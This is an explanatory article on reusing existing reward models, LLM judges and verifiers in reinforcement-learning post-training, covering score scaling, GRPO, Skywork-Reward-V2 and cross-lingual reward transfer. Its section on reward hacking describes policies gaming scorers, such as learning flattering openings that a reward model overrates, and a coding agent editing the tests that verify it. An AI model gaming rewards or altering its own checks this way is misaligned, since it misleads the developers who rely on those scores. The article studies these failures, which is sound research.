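# Reusing existing reward models and judges instead of training new ones

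## What reward models, judges and verifiers do, and how they can be reused

Reinforcement learning trains a language model from scores instead of from examples to copy. Developers usually apply it late, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions from written demonstrations. Researchers call the model in training the policy. Every answer the policy writes needs a score, and a program does the scoring because paying people to do it would be too expensive. For example, the training run in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced one of the most common training methods, used a pool of about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each question it drew, so a single pass over the pool would need roughly nine million scores.

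Developers can build that program for the job, which usually means paying for new preference data, or they can use one of the many that already exist. But the existing ones were designed to score other answers, and a scorer outputs a number for any text, even when that number is meaningless.

Training is a loop, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes it in one notation for all the main methods. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the scorer gives each answer a number, the reward signal. An update then changes the policy's weights so that the words of high-scoring answers become more probable after that prompt and the words of low-scoring answers less probable. The loop then repeats with the changed policy. The policy gets no better answers to learn from than its own, so the score has to reflect whatever the developers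 want from this stage of training.

### Three sources of reward

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer, which lets it take a prompt and an answer and output a single number as the answer's score. It is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which is better. The labels can come from people or from another language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the high cost of human labels as the main reason for the interest in machine labels. Once the model is trained, scoring takes little compute, because the model reads the answer once and generates no text.

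A reward model's typical errors come from the labels and the format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several. The standard training method cannot represent ties. It also reduces every quality of an answer to one number, so a safe but useless answer and a useful but slightly risky one are scored on the same scale, without anyone explicitly choosing how to weigh safety against usefulness. Longer answers also tend to score higher, because annotators were more likely to find something they wanted in them.

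A judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. It needs no additional training. The prompt often includes a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks one by one before a formula turns the marks into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents rubrics as the way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply correct, but notes that this approach depends heavily on the quality of the grader. The main expense of a judge comes at run time, since a large model has to read (and often reason about) every answer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which deals with comparing websites, notes that a reward model can be both more accurate and cheaper to run if there is enough training data from the domain. Judges are therefore attractive mainly where nobody has such data.

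Judges have well-known biases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) defines four:

- position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt;
- verbosity bias, higher marks for longer answers whatever their quality;
- self-preference, higher marks for text from the same model or its relatives;
- style bias, higher marks for a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

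*Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that a single judge's scores also vary from one run to the next. A simple way to reduce position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. Self-preference is harder to deal with in training, because developers who pick a judge from the model family they know best may well be training a policy from the same family.

A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, by comparing it with a reference answer or by running tests, and usually outputs 0 or 1. Verifiers are best suited to mathematics and programming. Somebody has to write the reference answers or tests, but checking each answer then costs little, apart from the computers that run the code. Because a verifier makes no judgments of taste, the model being trained has less to exploit. According to Wang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its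 reasoning model R1-Zero on rule-based checks alone and left out learned reward models for fear that the policy would learn to exploit them.

Verifiers still go wrong, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures by cause. The check may fail to run, so that a server fault looks like a wrong answer. The check may run properly but be too weak, as when a test suite omits the difficult cases and passes a program that handles only the easy ones. Or the policy may be able to change the check itself, as when a coding agent with permission to edit files can edit the tests. One could add mismatches of form, where a strict comparison returns 0 because the policy writes "0.5" and the reference answer is "1/2". Even a perfect verifier would measure only correctness, and not other qualities such as whether a person could follow the explanation.

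### What a reward model's number means

Nearly all reward models come from the same formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the answer the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other one. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores means a predicted 50% chance that an annotator prefers the first answer, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the annotator made.

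The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If the answers score 3 and 1, the prediction is 88%, and it is the same if they score 103 and 101. Training therefore leaves the zero point arbitrary, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any constant C(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. You therefore can't tell which answer is better by comparing a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 5 on another. A single score is also not the probability that an answer is correct, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that getting this probability requires fitting a separate conversion from scores to probabilities.

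The scale is a slightly different matter. In principle the formula does fix it, since a gap of 2 always stands for 88%. But that is 88% of the annotators who labelled one particular dataset. If one team's annotators agreed with each other nearly always and another team's agreed only most of the time, the model fitted to the first team's labels will tend to produce wider gaps for the same difference in quality. Reward models from separate projects thus share neither a zero nor a unit. (Scorers fitted to labels on single answers, "toxic" or "not toxic" for instance, do not have the free constant, which Eisenstein and colleagues also note.)

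Different reward models can score on different scales, so their scores have to be adjusted before they are used together. *CSPF* (2026), a method for fusing several frozen reward models, subtracts each model's average score over a training set and divides by the spread. This makes the models' scores more comparable overall, but it cannot remove an offset that differs between prompts. *DARC* (2026) does the same calculation separately within each prompt, which does remove that offset. However, the scorer then needs all the candidate answers before it can give any of them a final score, and the best of four bad answers can score as high as the best of four good ones.

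### From scores to updates

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the training method from *DeepSeekMath*, and it has the within-prompt calculation built in. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers. The advantage of an answer, which sets how strongly the update reinforces it, is

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a reward model scores four answers to one prompt 7, 5, 3 and 1, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is √5, about 2.24.

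| Answer | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +3 | +1.34 |
| B | 5 | +1 | +0.45 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | −3 | −1.34 |

The update makes A much more probable, B slightly more probable, and C and D less probable. Adding 100 to all four scores, or multiplying them all by 10, does not change the advantages, so the arbitrary zero and unit of a single reused reward model do not matter. They do matter when the developer adds its raw scores to those of a second scorer, because the scorer with the larger numbers can then dominate the total, as *Two is better than one* (2026) explains.

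If a verifier marks one answer in four as correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the same formula gives advantages of +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives four answers with scores of 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99 advantages about as large as those of four answers with very different scores, even though gaps that small are probably noise. Some developers have dropped the division for this sort of reason. Wang and colleagues report that OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish every stage of its training, only subtracts the group mean, while Magistral, from the French company Mistral, divides by the spread over a whole batch of prompts instead. In both variants, the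 scale of the reward model's scores matters again, at least in part, because a prompt on which it happens to produce wide gaps affects the policy more than a prompt with narrow ones.

Most setups add a brake. The KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Training then maximises

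average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL term is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer is now than at the start of training, averaged over the policy's own answers. An answer that has become ten times as probable contributes log 10, about 2.3. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and put the term directly into the loss, whereas the older practice was to subtract it from the reward before computing the advantages. The term is a common safeguard, but OLMo 3 and Magistral leave it out.

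A scorer can also be used without training anything. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. This moves compute from training to inference, since every reply takes n attempts. Best-of-n needs less from the scorer than GRPO does, because only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps. It also moves the output only a limited distance from the original policy. Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper bound on the KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and grows slowly after that.

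### Reward hacking and the ageing of a scorer

Every scorer makes mistakes, and training reinforces the ones that raise the policy's score. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that open with a compliment to the user. Among the 64 answers to a prompt, a few open that way by chance. They score slightly above the group's average, so the update makes compliments more frequent. This repeats until nearly every answer opens with a compliment and the average score has risen. Raising the score without getting better at what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. The policy doesn't need to intend it, because selecting for a high score selects for whatever raises it, including both quality and scoring errors in the policy's favour. Best-of-n sampling has the same effect, which gets stronger as n grows.

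The mixture tends to get worse over a training run because the policy's answers change while the reward model does not. A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, and its accuracy is known only on answers like those. If the preference pairs contain answers of 100 to 300 words, and the longer answer was usually better, then favoring longer answers is a sound rule within that range. Once the policy writes 900-word answers, the reward model is applying this rule to lengths no annotator judged, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps the reader.

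Unlike a reward model, a judge has no fixed training set of graded answers, but somebody probably checked it against human verdicts on a sample of answers. That check also becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the sample. A verifier is affected least, because whether 17 is the right answer doesn't depend on who wrote it. However, its tests leave out some cases. These gaps may be harmless while the policy produces real attempts at the problem, but they become important once it happens to produce an answer that passes without solving the problem.

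Developers can update the scorer as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's recent answers, with 10% of older data mixed in, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that a scorer's reliability needs to be rechecked as the policy changes. The KL penalty instead slows the policy's changes, but it penalizes real improvements at the same rate as hacks.

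The penalty has another weakness when the scorer is reused. It keeps the policy close to its starting model, which helps only if the scorer was accurate on that model's answers. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the preference data used to train the scorer generally comes from some other model. This is almost guaranteed for a reward model downloaded from another project. The policy's answers may therefore be unlike the scorer's training data from the first step of training, before the policy has changed at all.

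### Forms of reuse, and two kinds of conflict

Reuse takes three forms.

- **Unchanged:** the developer takes an existing reward model, judge or verifier and trains against its scores as they come.
- **Adapted:** the developer corrects or extends an existing scorer with a modest amount of new data, or carries it over to a language, domain or medium for which nobody built it.
- **Combined:** the developer puts several existing scorers together, by averaging them, by choosing among them for each prompt, or by giving each of them a different part of the job.

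*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a typical example of combining a judge with a verifier. The judge scores each output on five criteria, and the verifier gives 0 or 1 where the data allows such a check. The developers rescale the scores so that both have a maximum of 25, then weight them nine to one in favor of the judge. They include the verifier to guard against reward hacking.

Combined scorers can conflict in two different ways. The first is disagreement, where both scorers are meant to measure the same thing but give different verdicts, so at least one is wrong. For example, two bathroom scales might show 70 kg and 73 kg for the same person. More evidence helps in this case, so the owner can average the readings, buy a third scale, or use a known weight to find out which scale is faulty.

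A family looking for a home wants a large garden and a short walk to the city centre, but among the houses it can afford, those with larger gardens are farther from the centre. Even perfectly accurate measurements of both would not remove this trade-off, so someone has to decide how much extra walking a larger garden is worth.

The standard trade-off in language models is between helpfulness and harmlessness. A refusal is harmless but unhelpful, while a complete answer to a dangerous question is helpful but harmful. If the developer adds the two scores, a high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Averaging is reasonable when two scores are noisy measurements of the same quantity. When the scores measure properties that trade off, averaging fixes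 how much of one can be exchanged for the other, often without anyone noticing that this was a choice.

In practice, errors and trade-offs can be hard to tell apart, because reward models compress many qualities into one number. Two reward models labelled "helpfulness" may disagree about an answer because one of them scored it wrongly. They may also disagree because one was trained on annotators who liked brevity and the other on annotators who liked detail, in which case neither model has made an error and the conflict is a trade-off between those qualities. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the answers on which the models differ, and preferably the instructions the annotators were given.

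## Building a new reward model: Skywork-Reward-V2

Whether reuse is worthwhile depends on what a developer could gain by building a new reward model instead. Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight reward models from the company Skywork AI, is a useful comparison because its developers published most of their method. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and no changes to the architecture. Any advantage over older reward models therefore has to come from the preference data or from the language models they started with. Almost every component of the series already existed.

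### From 40 million public pairs to 26 million

The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models. The team first tried generating new answers to the existing prompts but found this too expensive at scale, so it focused on deciding which existing labels to trust. Before each round, the team removed duplicates and any pair whose prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt.

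People took part only in the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs over eight rounds. It began with 80,000 pairs from the previous generation of Skywork reward models. For each pair, language models wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and how to judge that pair. Annotators read the notes and decided which answer was better. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult leading language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. If an annotator couldn't decide, the team discarded the pair.

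These human-checked pairs formed the "gold" set, which the team used mainly to test the reward model. It trained the model on a "silver" set that judges labelled. Each round had three steps.

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For every gold pair, a search program pulled similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched eight if the reward model had picked the wrong answer. If the model had picked the right answer with probability p, it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95. New labels therefore went mostly to the kinds of pairs the model got wrong.
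3. Several judges labelled the new pairs. Each judge's prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs with the human verdicts. The judges answered repeatedly, and the team combined the answers within each judge and then across judges.

The judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models. Towards the end, the team added newer ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

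The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. The team kept pairs whose original label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage and used the judges to decide the rest, again with gold examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate reward model on only the gold pairs to use as a stricter filter. A pair passed this filter if its original label matched the new model's prediction and that of either the judges or the other reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling. In total, the team kept 26 million pairs and filtered out 14 million.

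### Quality against quantity

Liu and colleagues tested how much this checking helped on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. The table gives the average benchmark scores of reward models trained on the starting data and on all the data accumulated after eight rounds.

| Treatment of the data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no checking | 70.0 | 72.2 |
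| Checked by judges and a reward model, without human examples | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Checked with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data barely helped when nobody checked it. Adding another 12 million unchecked pairs in the second stage gave no improvement over the starting model. The team also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 popular public datasets. The best of these scored 69.4, and a model trained on all 39 datasets together scored 68.9. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

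The gain in the last row comes from pairs whose original labels were apparently wrong. Reversing a label takes no extra work and makes the pair useful for training.

People contributed more than their small share of the labels would suggest. In an experiment limited to the first round, filtering by judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the judges similar human-labelled examples improved on plain judge labelling by 0.9. The gain from human labels depended on what the annotators had to work with. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. With the notes the gain was 1.1, and with search engines and language models as well it was 3.2. A developer who buys ordinary preference labels, made without this support, may get a gain much closer to 0.4.

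The team also compared labelling methods by how often they matched the gold labels. On objective questions, judges alone matched 75% of the time, people without language-model tools 81%, and judges given retrieved human examples 93%. The last figure is probably a little high, because the annotators who made the gold labels had used language models themselves.

In one check, the team reused two of its own earlier reward models, unchanged, as filters for the second stage. Both were among the best public reward models at the time. People agreed with 69% and 72% of the labels these models kept, but with only 57% and 61% of the labels they reversed. Using both models together was no better than using the stronger one alone. The new pair of filters reached 86% and 92%.

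The starting model also matters. Training on the same 26 million pairs produced an average score of 85.8 with Llama-3.1-8B and 79.3 with Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size. This 6.5-point gap is larger than many of the gains from better data, and the team does not explain it.

### The trained model against its own judges

Judges had labelled so much of the data that it raises the question of whether the developers needed a reward model at all. Liu and colleagues combined these judges into one ensemble and ran it on the same seven benchmarks. The table compares the ensemble with the standard 8-billion-parameter reward model and with an experimental variant that also learned from rejected pairs with reversed labels.

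| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Standard model | Variant with reversed pairs | Judge ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | chat, safety, reasoning | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | six harder skills | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | choices of real users | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | answers with a known solution | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RMB | helpfulness and harmlessness | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
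| RM-Bench | substance over style | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | hard questions of correctness | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

Only the experimental variant of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 88.6, the figure usually quoted against 86.0. The standard model is about level with the judges. The variant's lead depends on the reversed pairs. People agreed with 92% of a sample of reversals, but the team calls the improvement purely empirical and left a proper investigation for later.

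The averages also don't show that the judges did better on both benchmarks about correctness, while the reward model did better on those that depend more on taste, style or safety. The judges presumably did better on correctness because a strong language model can work through a problem before giving its verdict. The ensemble was also weaker than it could have been, because the team couldn't afford many repeated answers from expensive models such as o3.

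So a developer who can already call these judges gains little accuracy by training a reward model on their labels. The main gain is lower running costs, because one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model replaces several long answers from each of a dozen or so much larger models. Skywork-Reward-V2 is in this sense a slightly corrected copy of existing judges that is cheaper to run and was made with existing preference pairs. The new material was the set of human labels, which the team estimates was a couple of percent of the training pool.

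### Does a high benchmark score mean better training?

All of these comparisons use benchmarks, in which a reward model picks the best of a few prepared answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of the harder benchmarks and tests how well it predicts results in practice. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions ("answer without the letter u"), staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. Outside the ties domain, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. Questions in the ties domain have several right answers, such as "name a color of the rainbow", and the model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps among the right ones. Reward models score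 about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

In Malik and colleagues' 2025 ranking, the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model came first with a score of 84.1. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge from Contextual AI that marks answers against a rubric, came second with 82.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge without further training, scored 79.5. A different public reward model may lead as of October 2026.

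For best-of-n, the benchmark predicts results well. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics and programming, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT from the Allen Institute for AI, was fairly weak. They also tried stronger models, but so many of their answers were correct that the choice between them mattered less.

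The results were different in training. The same researchers trained the Tulu model with 17 reward models using PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement-learning method than GRPO. PPO estimates the expected score with an extra network, while GRPO uses the average of a group. The researchers evaluated the trained models on nine tests, on which the policy had averaged 54.1 before PPO.

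| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, with prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 of the same kind, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with prompts from a different dataset | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

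(The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so the numbers are comparable only down a column.)

Very bad reward models harmed the policy, but above a score of about 50, higher scores brought no visible benefit. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The two base models are closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same Llama model. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

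Malik and colleagues don't report the correlation between a reward model's score and the performance of the policy PPO trains with it. It is about −0.7 when calculated from their published results, excluding the three deliberately spoiled models. This doesn't show that better reward models generally train worse policies, because the researchers chose which combinations to run and the highest scorers happened to be the mismatched ones. But picking the top-ranked model would have been the worst choice in this experiment. They recommend copying the recipe of a good reward model and applying it to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished model, which is the simplest kind of reuse.

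The Skywork results make the argument less general. When Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy with their Llama-based reward model, its average on four chat benchmarks rose from 40.0 after supervised training to 52.3, slightly above Qwen's official chat model, even though the reward model and the policy came from different companies. An older Llama-based Skywork reward model raised the Qwen policy to 45.9 but lowered a Llama policy from 33.2 to 31.6, the opposite of what we would expect if using the same model family always helped. The prompts for this training came from the same pool as the preference data, which may have helped the new reward model. The chat benchmarks also measure different qualities from the nine tests in the PPO experiment. It is best to treat a mismatch of base models as a serious risk and check for problems with a short trial run.

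Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about accuracy in an earlier paper, *Elephant in the Room*. They ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter policy with four reward models of about the same size. The reward models' accuracies on a cleaned test set were 46%, 70%, 72% and 78%, where guessing gets 50%. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's answer to the dataset's preferred answer in 51%, 58%, 80% and 80% of cases respectively. The main differences are at the bottom of the accuracy range, so the result fits the later finding that accuracy matters until a reward model is decent and much less after that. The policy trained with the least accurate reward model got the highest scores during training, which illustrates that scores from different reward models are not comparable.

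### Errors that help and errors that harm

Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while training does not. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which mistakes matter for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the pressure to make an answer more common is

pressure = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

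Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and a bad one the rest of the time, and the correct scores are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.62. The pressure on the excellent answer is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the pressure on the mediocre answer is 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The mediocre answer therefore grows much faster, although its score is lower. Once the policy writes it nearly every time, the average is close to 0.8, excellent answers hardly ever appear, and training can stall for a very long time.

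Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average falls to −0.98, so only the excellent answer gets positive pressure, and the policy moves straight towards it. The wrong score speeds up training, even though a benchmark could count it as a mistake.

Other mistakes make little difference in this analysis. An answer that the policy almost never writes has little influence whatever its score. An answer that scores below the policy's average usually has little influence too, because training suppresses it anyway. The harmful mistakes are high scores for bad answers, which lead to reward hacking, and middling scores for bad answers that the policy already writes often, which can trap it in the way just described. How a mistake affects training depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one policy and fail with another.

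The mathematics covers a single prompt and a model much simpler than a real language model, but Shang and colleagues also found the trap in practice. They trained a small Qwen model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, a policy that earned half a point for each instruction sometimes learned only the easy one, while a policy that earned a point only for following both learned both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

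They also trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and compared each reward model's accuracy with how much the quality of the policy's answers improved. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A modified accuracy measure, which ignores mistakes about answers that score below the policy's average, usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. These experiments used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for true quality, so ArmoRM's own errors could explain some of the weak correlation. The researchers report similar trends when a GPT model compared the answers instead.

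A benchmark is good for ruling out bad reward models and for choosing a best-of-n scorer, but it is a poor way to choose between several decent reward models for training.

### What new preference data costs

Liu and colleagues give more cost figures for Skywork-Reward-V2 than most developers do, but no total. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, taking between ten seconds and five minutes per label. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and $8,000 to $80,000 in payments. The team gives only an upper limit for the number of human-verified pairs, 500,000, which would cost at most $350,000. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the real cost was higher than the payments. The team does not say what it spent on the judges, which had to label many pairs several times each.

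The team also offers a hypothetical budget of $50,000 for a developer who wants to match the best older reward model. They assume that a human label costs 50 cents, a judge's label made with human examples costs 5 cents, and automatic filtering costs 1 cent per pair. In one suggested split, the developer buys 50,000 human labels and 500,000 judge labels, then filters several million more pairs. But the labels alone use up the $50,000, so the filtering would need extra money. The example still gives a useful order of magnitude of tens of thousands of dollars, mostly for labels.

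For comparison, *Elephant in the Room* paid three postgraduates $0.05 per judgment, each taking about 20 seconds. The judgments were used to evaluate finished policies and involved none of Skywork's fact-checking, which probably explains much of the difference.

Training a reward model seems to take modest compute compared with using it. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over the data, and 1,280 in total for a 70-billion-parameter one. Each of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, twelve times as much as one pass with the smaller reward model. However, their datasets had at most about 350,000 pairs. If compute grows in proportion to the data, Skywork's 26 million pairs would take several thousand GPU-hours. The Skywork team reports using 64 Nvidia H800 GPUs but doesn't say for how long.

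Training a reward model on public preference data may be a middle course between downloading one and commissioning new labels. Malik and colleagues combined two public datasets, about 350,000 preference pairs, and used them to train a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2, 11 points below the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model, but required no new labels. This approach also lets developers start from the same base model as their policy, which mattered more in the PPO experiments than the difference in score.

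## Moving a reward model to a new language, domain or medium

A developer who wants to align a model that writes Turkish or answers questions about photographs may find neither a suitable reward model nor the preference pairs to train one. But there are many reward models that handle only English text. The developer can use one of these unchanged and hope that it also scores answers accurately in the new setting, or average its weights with those of a model that already handles Turkish or images.

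### An English reward model for a Turkish policy

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model trained on ratings in one language can be used unchanged in another. A reward model trained on English ratings can score Turkish text at all because its multilingual base model was already trained on a lot of Turkish.

For summarization, the team had human ratings of single summaries ("good" or "bad") in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue, it had preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian. In each language, the team trained a policy on demonstrations, then optimized it with each language's reward model in turn, using either PPO or best-of-64. PPO barely improved the dialogue policies with any reward model, so the dialogue results rest mainly on best-of-64.

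Evaluators compared each improved policy's answers with those of the same policy before improvement, so a win rate of 50% means no gain. The language models PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 judged every combination of languages and agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other. The table gives their verdicts on best-of-64 summaries.

| Policy's language | Own-language reward model, PaLM-2-L | English reward model, PaLM-2-L | Own-language reward model, GPT-4 | English reward model, GPT-4 |
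|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 52.6 |
| Spanish | 62.4 | 66.1 | 59.8 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 63.6 | 70.7 | 63.0 | 70.2 |
| Turkish | 60.4 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Vietnamese | 58.0 | 63.1 | 56.5 | 62.1 |

The English reward model beat the native one in all five languages, according to both judges. People evaluated only English and Spanish policies. They preferred the improved policy in all 22 combinations with a foreign reward model, with win rates of at least 51.9%. The highest win rate, 71.4%, came from using a Spanish reward model to choose English dialogue answers, compared with 67.6% for the English reward model.

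With PaLM-2-L as the judge, four of the 30 cross-lingual combinations had win rates below 50% for best-of-64 summaries, and all four applied a Russian or Vietnamese reward model to German or English. Yet under PPO the Vietnamese reward model was the best of the six for English summaries, with a human-judged win rate of 66.2%, compared with 52.3% in best-of-n. The scale of its rewards may be part of the reason. All the PPO runs used the same KL coefficient, and the Vietnamese reward model moved the English policy nearly twice as far from its starting point as the English reward model did (a KL divergence of 2.52 against 1.32).

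An alternative is to translate the preference data and train a reward model in the policy's language. This did slightly worse on average (57.5% against 58.8%) and requires a separate reward model for every language. Translating the demonstrations for the initial policy lowered performance much more, partly because the translated texts came from a different genre, such as news instead of how-to articles.

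### Why did foreign reward models sometimes win?

Wu and colleagues suggest that the language mismatch protects the policy from overfitting. Suppose German raters preferred summaries containing a stock phrase. The German reward model would learn this preference, and a German policy could raise its score by using the phrase everywhere. The English reward model has quirks too, but they concern English phrases that a German policy rarely writes.

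The paper offers little direct evidence that a language mismatch protects against over-optimization by making the reward model rely less on particular words. If a reward model relies heavily on particular words, a formula that only counts words should predict its scores well. Such a formula explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models scored their own language and 63% when they scored a foreign one. The paper also found no sign that policies that had moved further from their starting point were over-optimized, so there was less over-optimization for a mismatch to prevent.

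If the mismatch itself helped, foreign reward models should usually beat the native one. In the human evaluations they did so in 12 of 22 comparisons, which is close to chance. Most of the margins were smaller than the sampling error, about 6 points under PPO (250 answers per combination) and 10 points under best-of-n (100 answers). With PaLM-2-L as the judge of best-of-64 summaries, foreign reward models won in 17 of 30 cases, but five of those wins came from the English reward model, and no foreign reward model beat it on English summaries.

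Perhaps the English reward model was better because it had more training data. For summarization, it had 14,031 examples, while the others had between 7,679 and 8,741. In dialogue, the English, Spanish and Russian reward models had about 22,000, 14,000 and 2,600 examples, and under best-of-64 both language-model judges ranked them in that order for every policy. The order did not always hold under PPO, where the gains were tiny. Data can't be the whole explanation, though, because in summarization GPT-4 judged the Turkish reward model, with only 7,855 examples, better than the native one in all five other languages under best-of-64.

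In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) controlled for differences in training data by machine-translating 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a reward model on each version, using two base models. On translated copies of RewardBench, the English reward models still scored an average of 2.6 to 6.0 points higher than those trained in the language of the test. Protection from overfitting cannot explain this advantage, because the benchmark has fixed answers and no policy that could overfit.

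Hong and colleagues propose that training on English disturbs the base model least. They measured how similar the model's internal representations of the same text were across five languages. English training kept the representations closest to the base model's, while Korean training made them most similar across languages. This explanation fits the results, but poor translation could also explain them, since every non-English reward model was trained on machine-translated text. The English models' lead was largest on reasoning (26.7 points in one Chinese comparison), a category made up of code and maths, which a translation system can easily garble.

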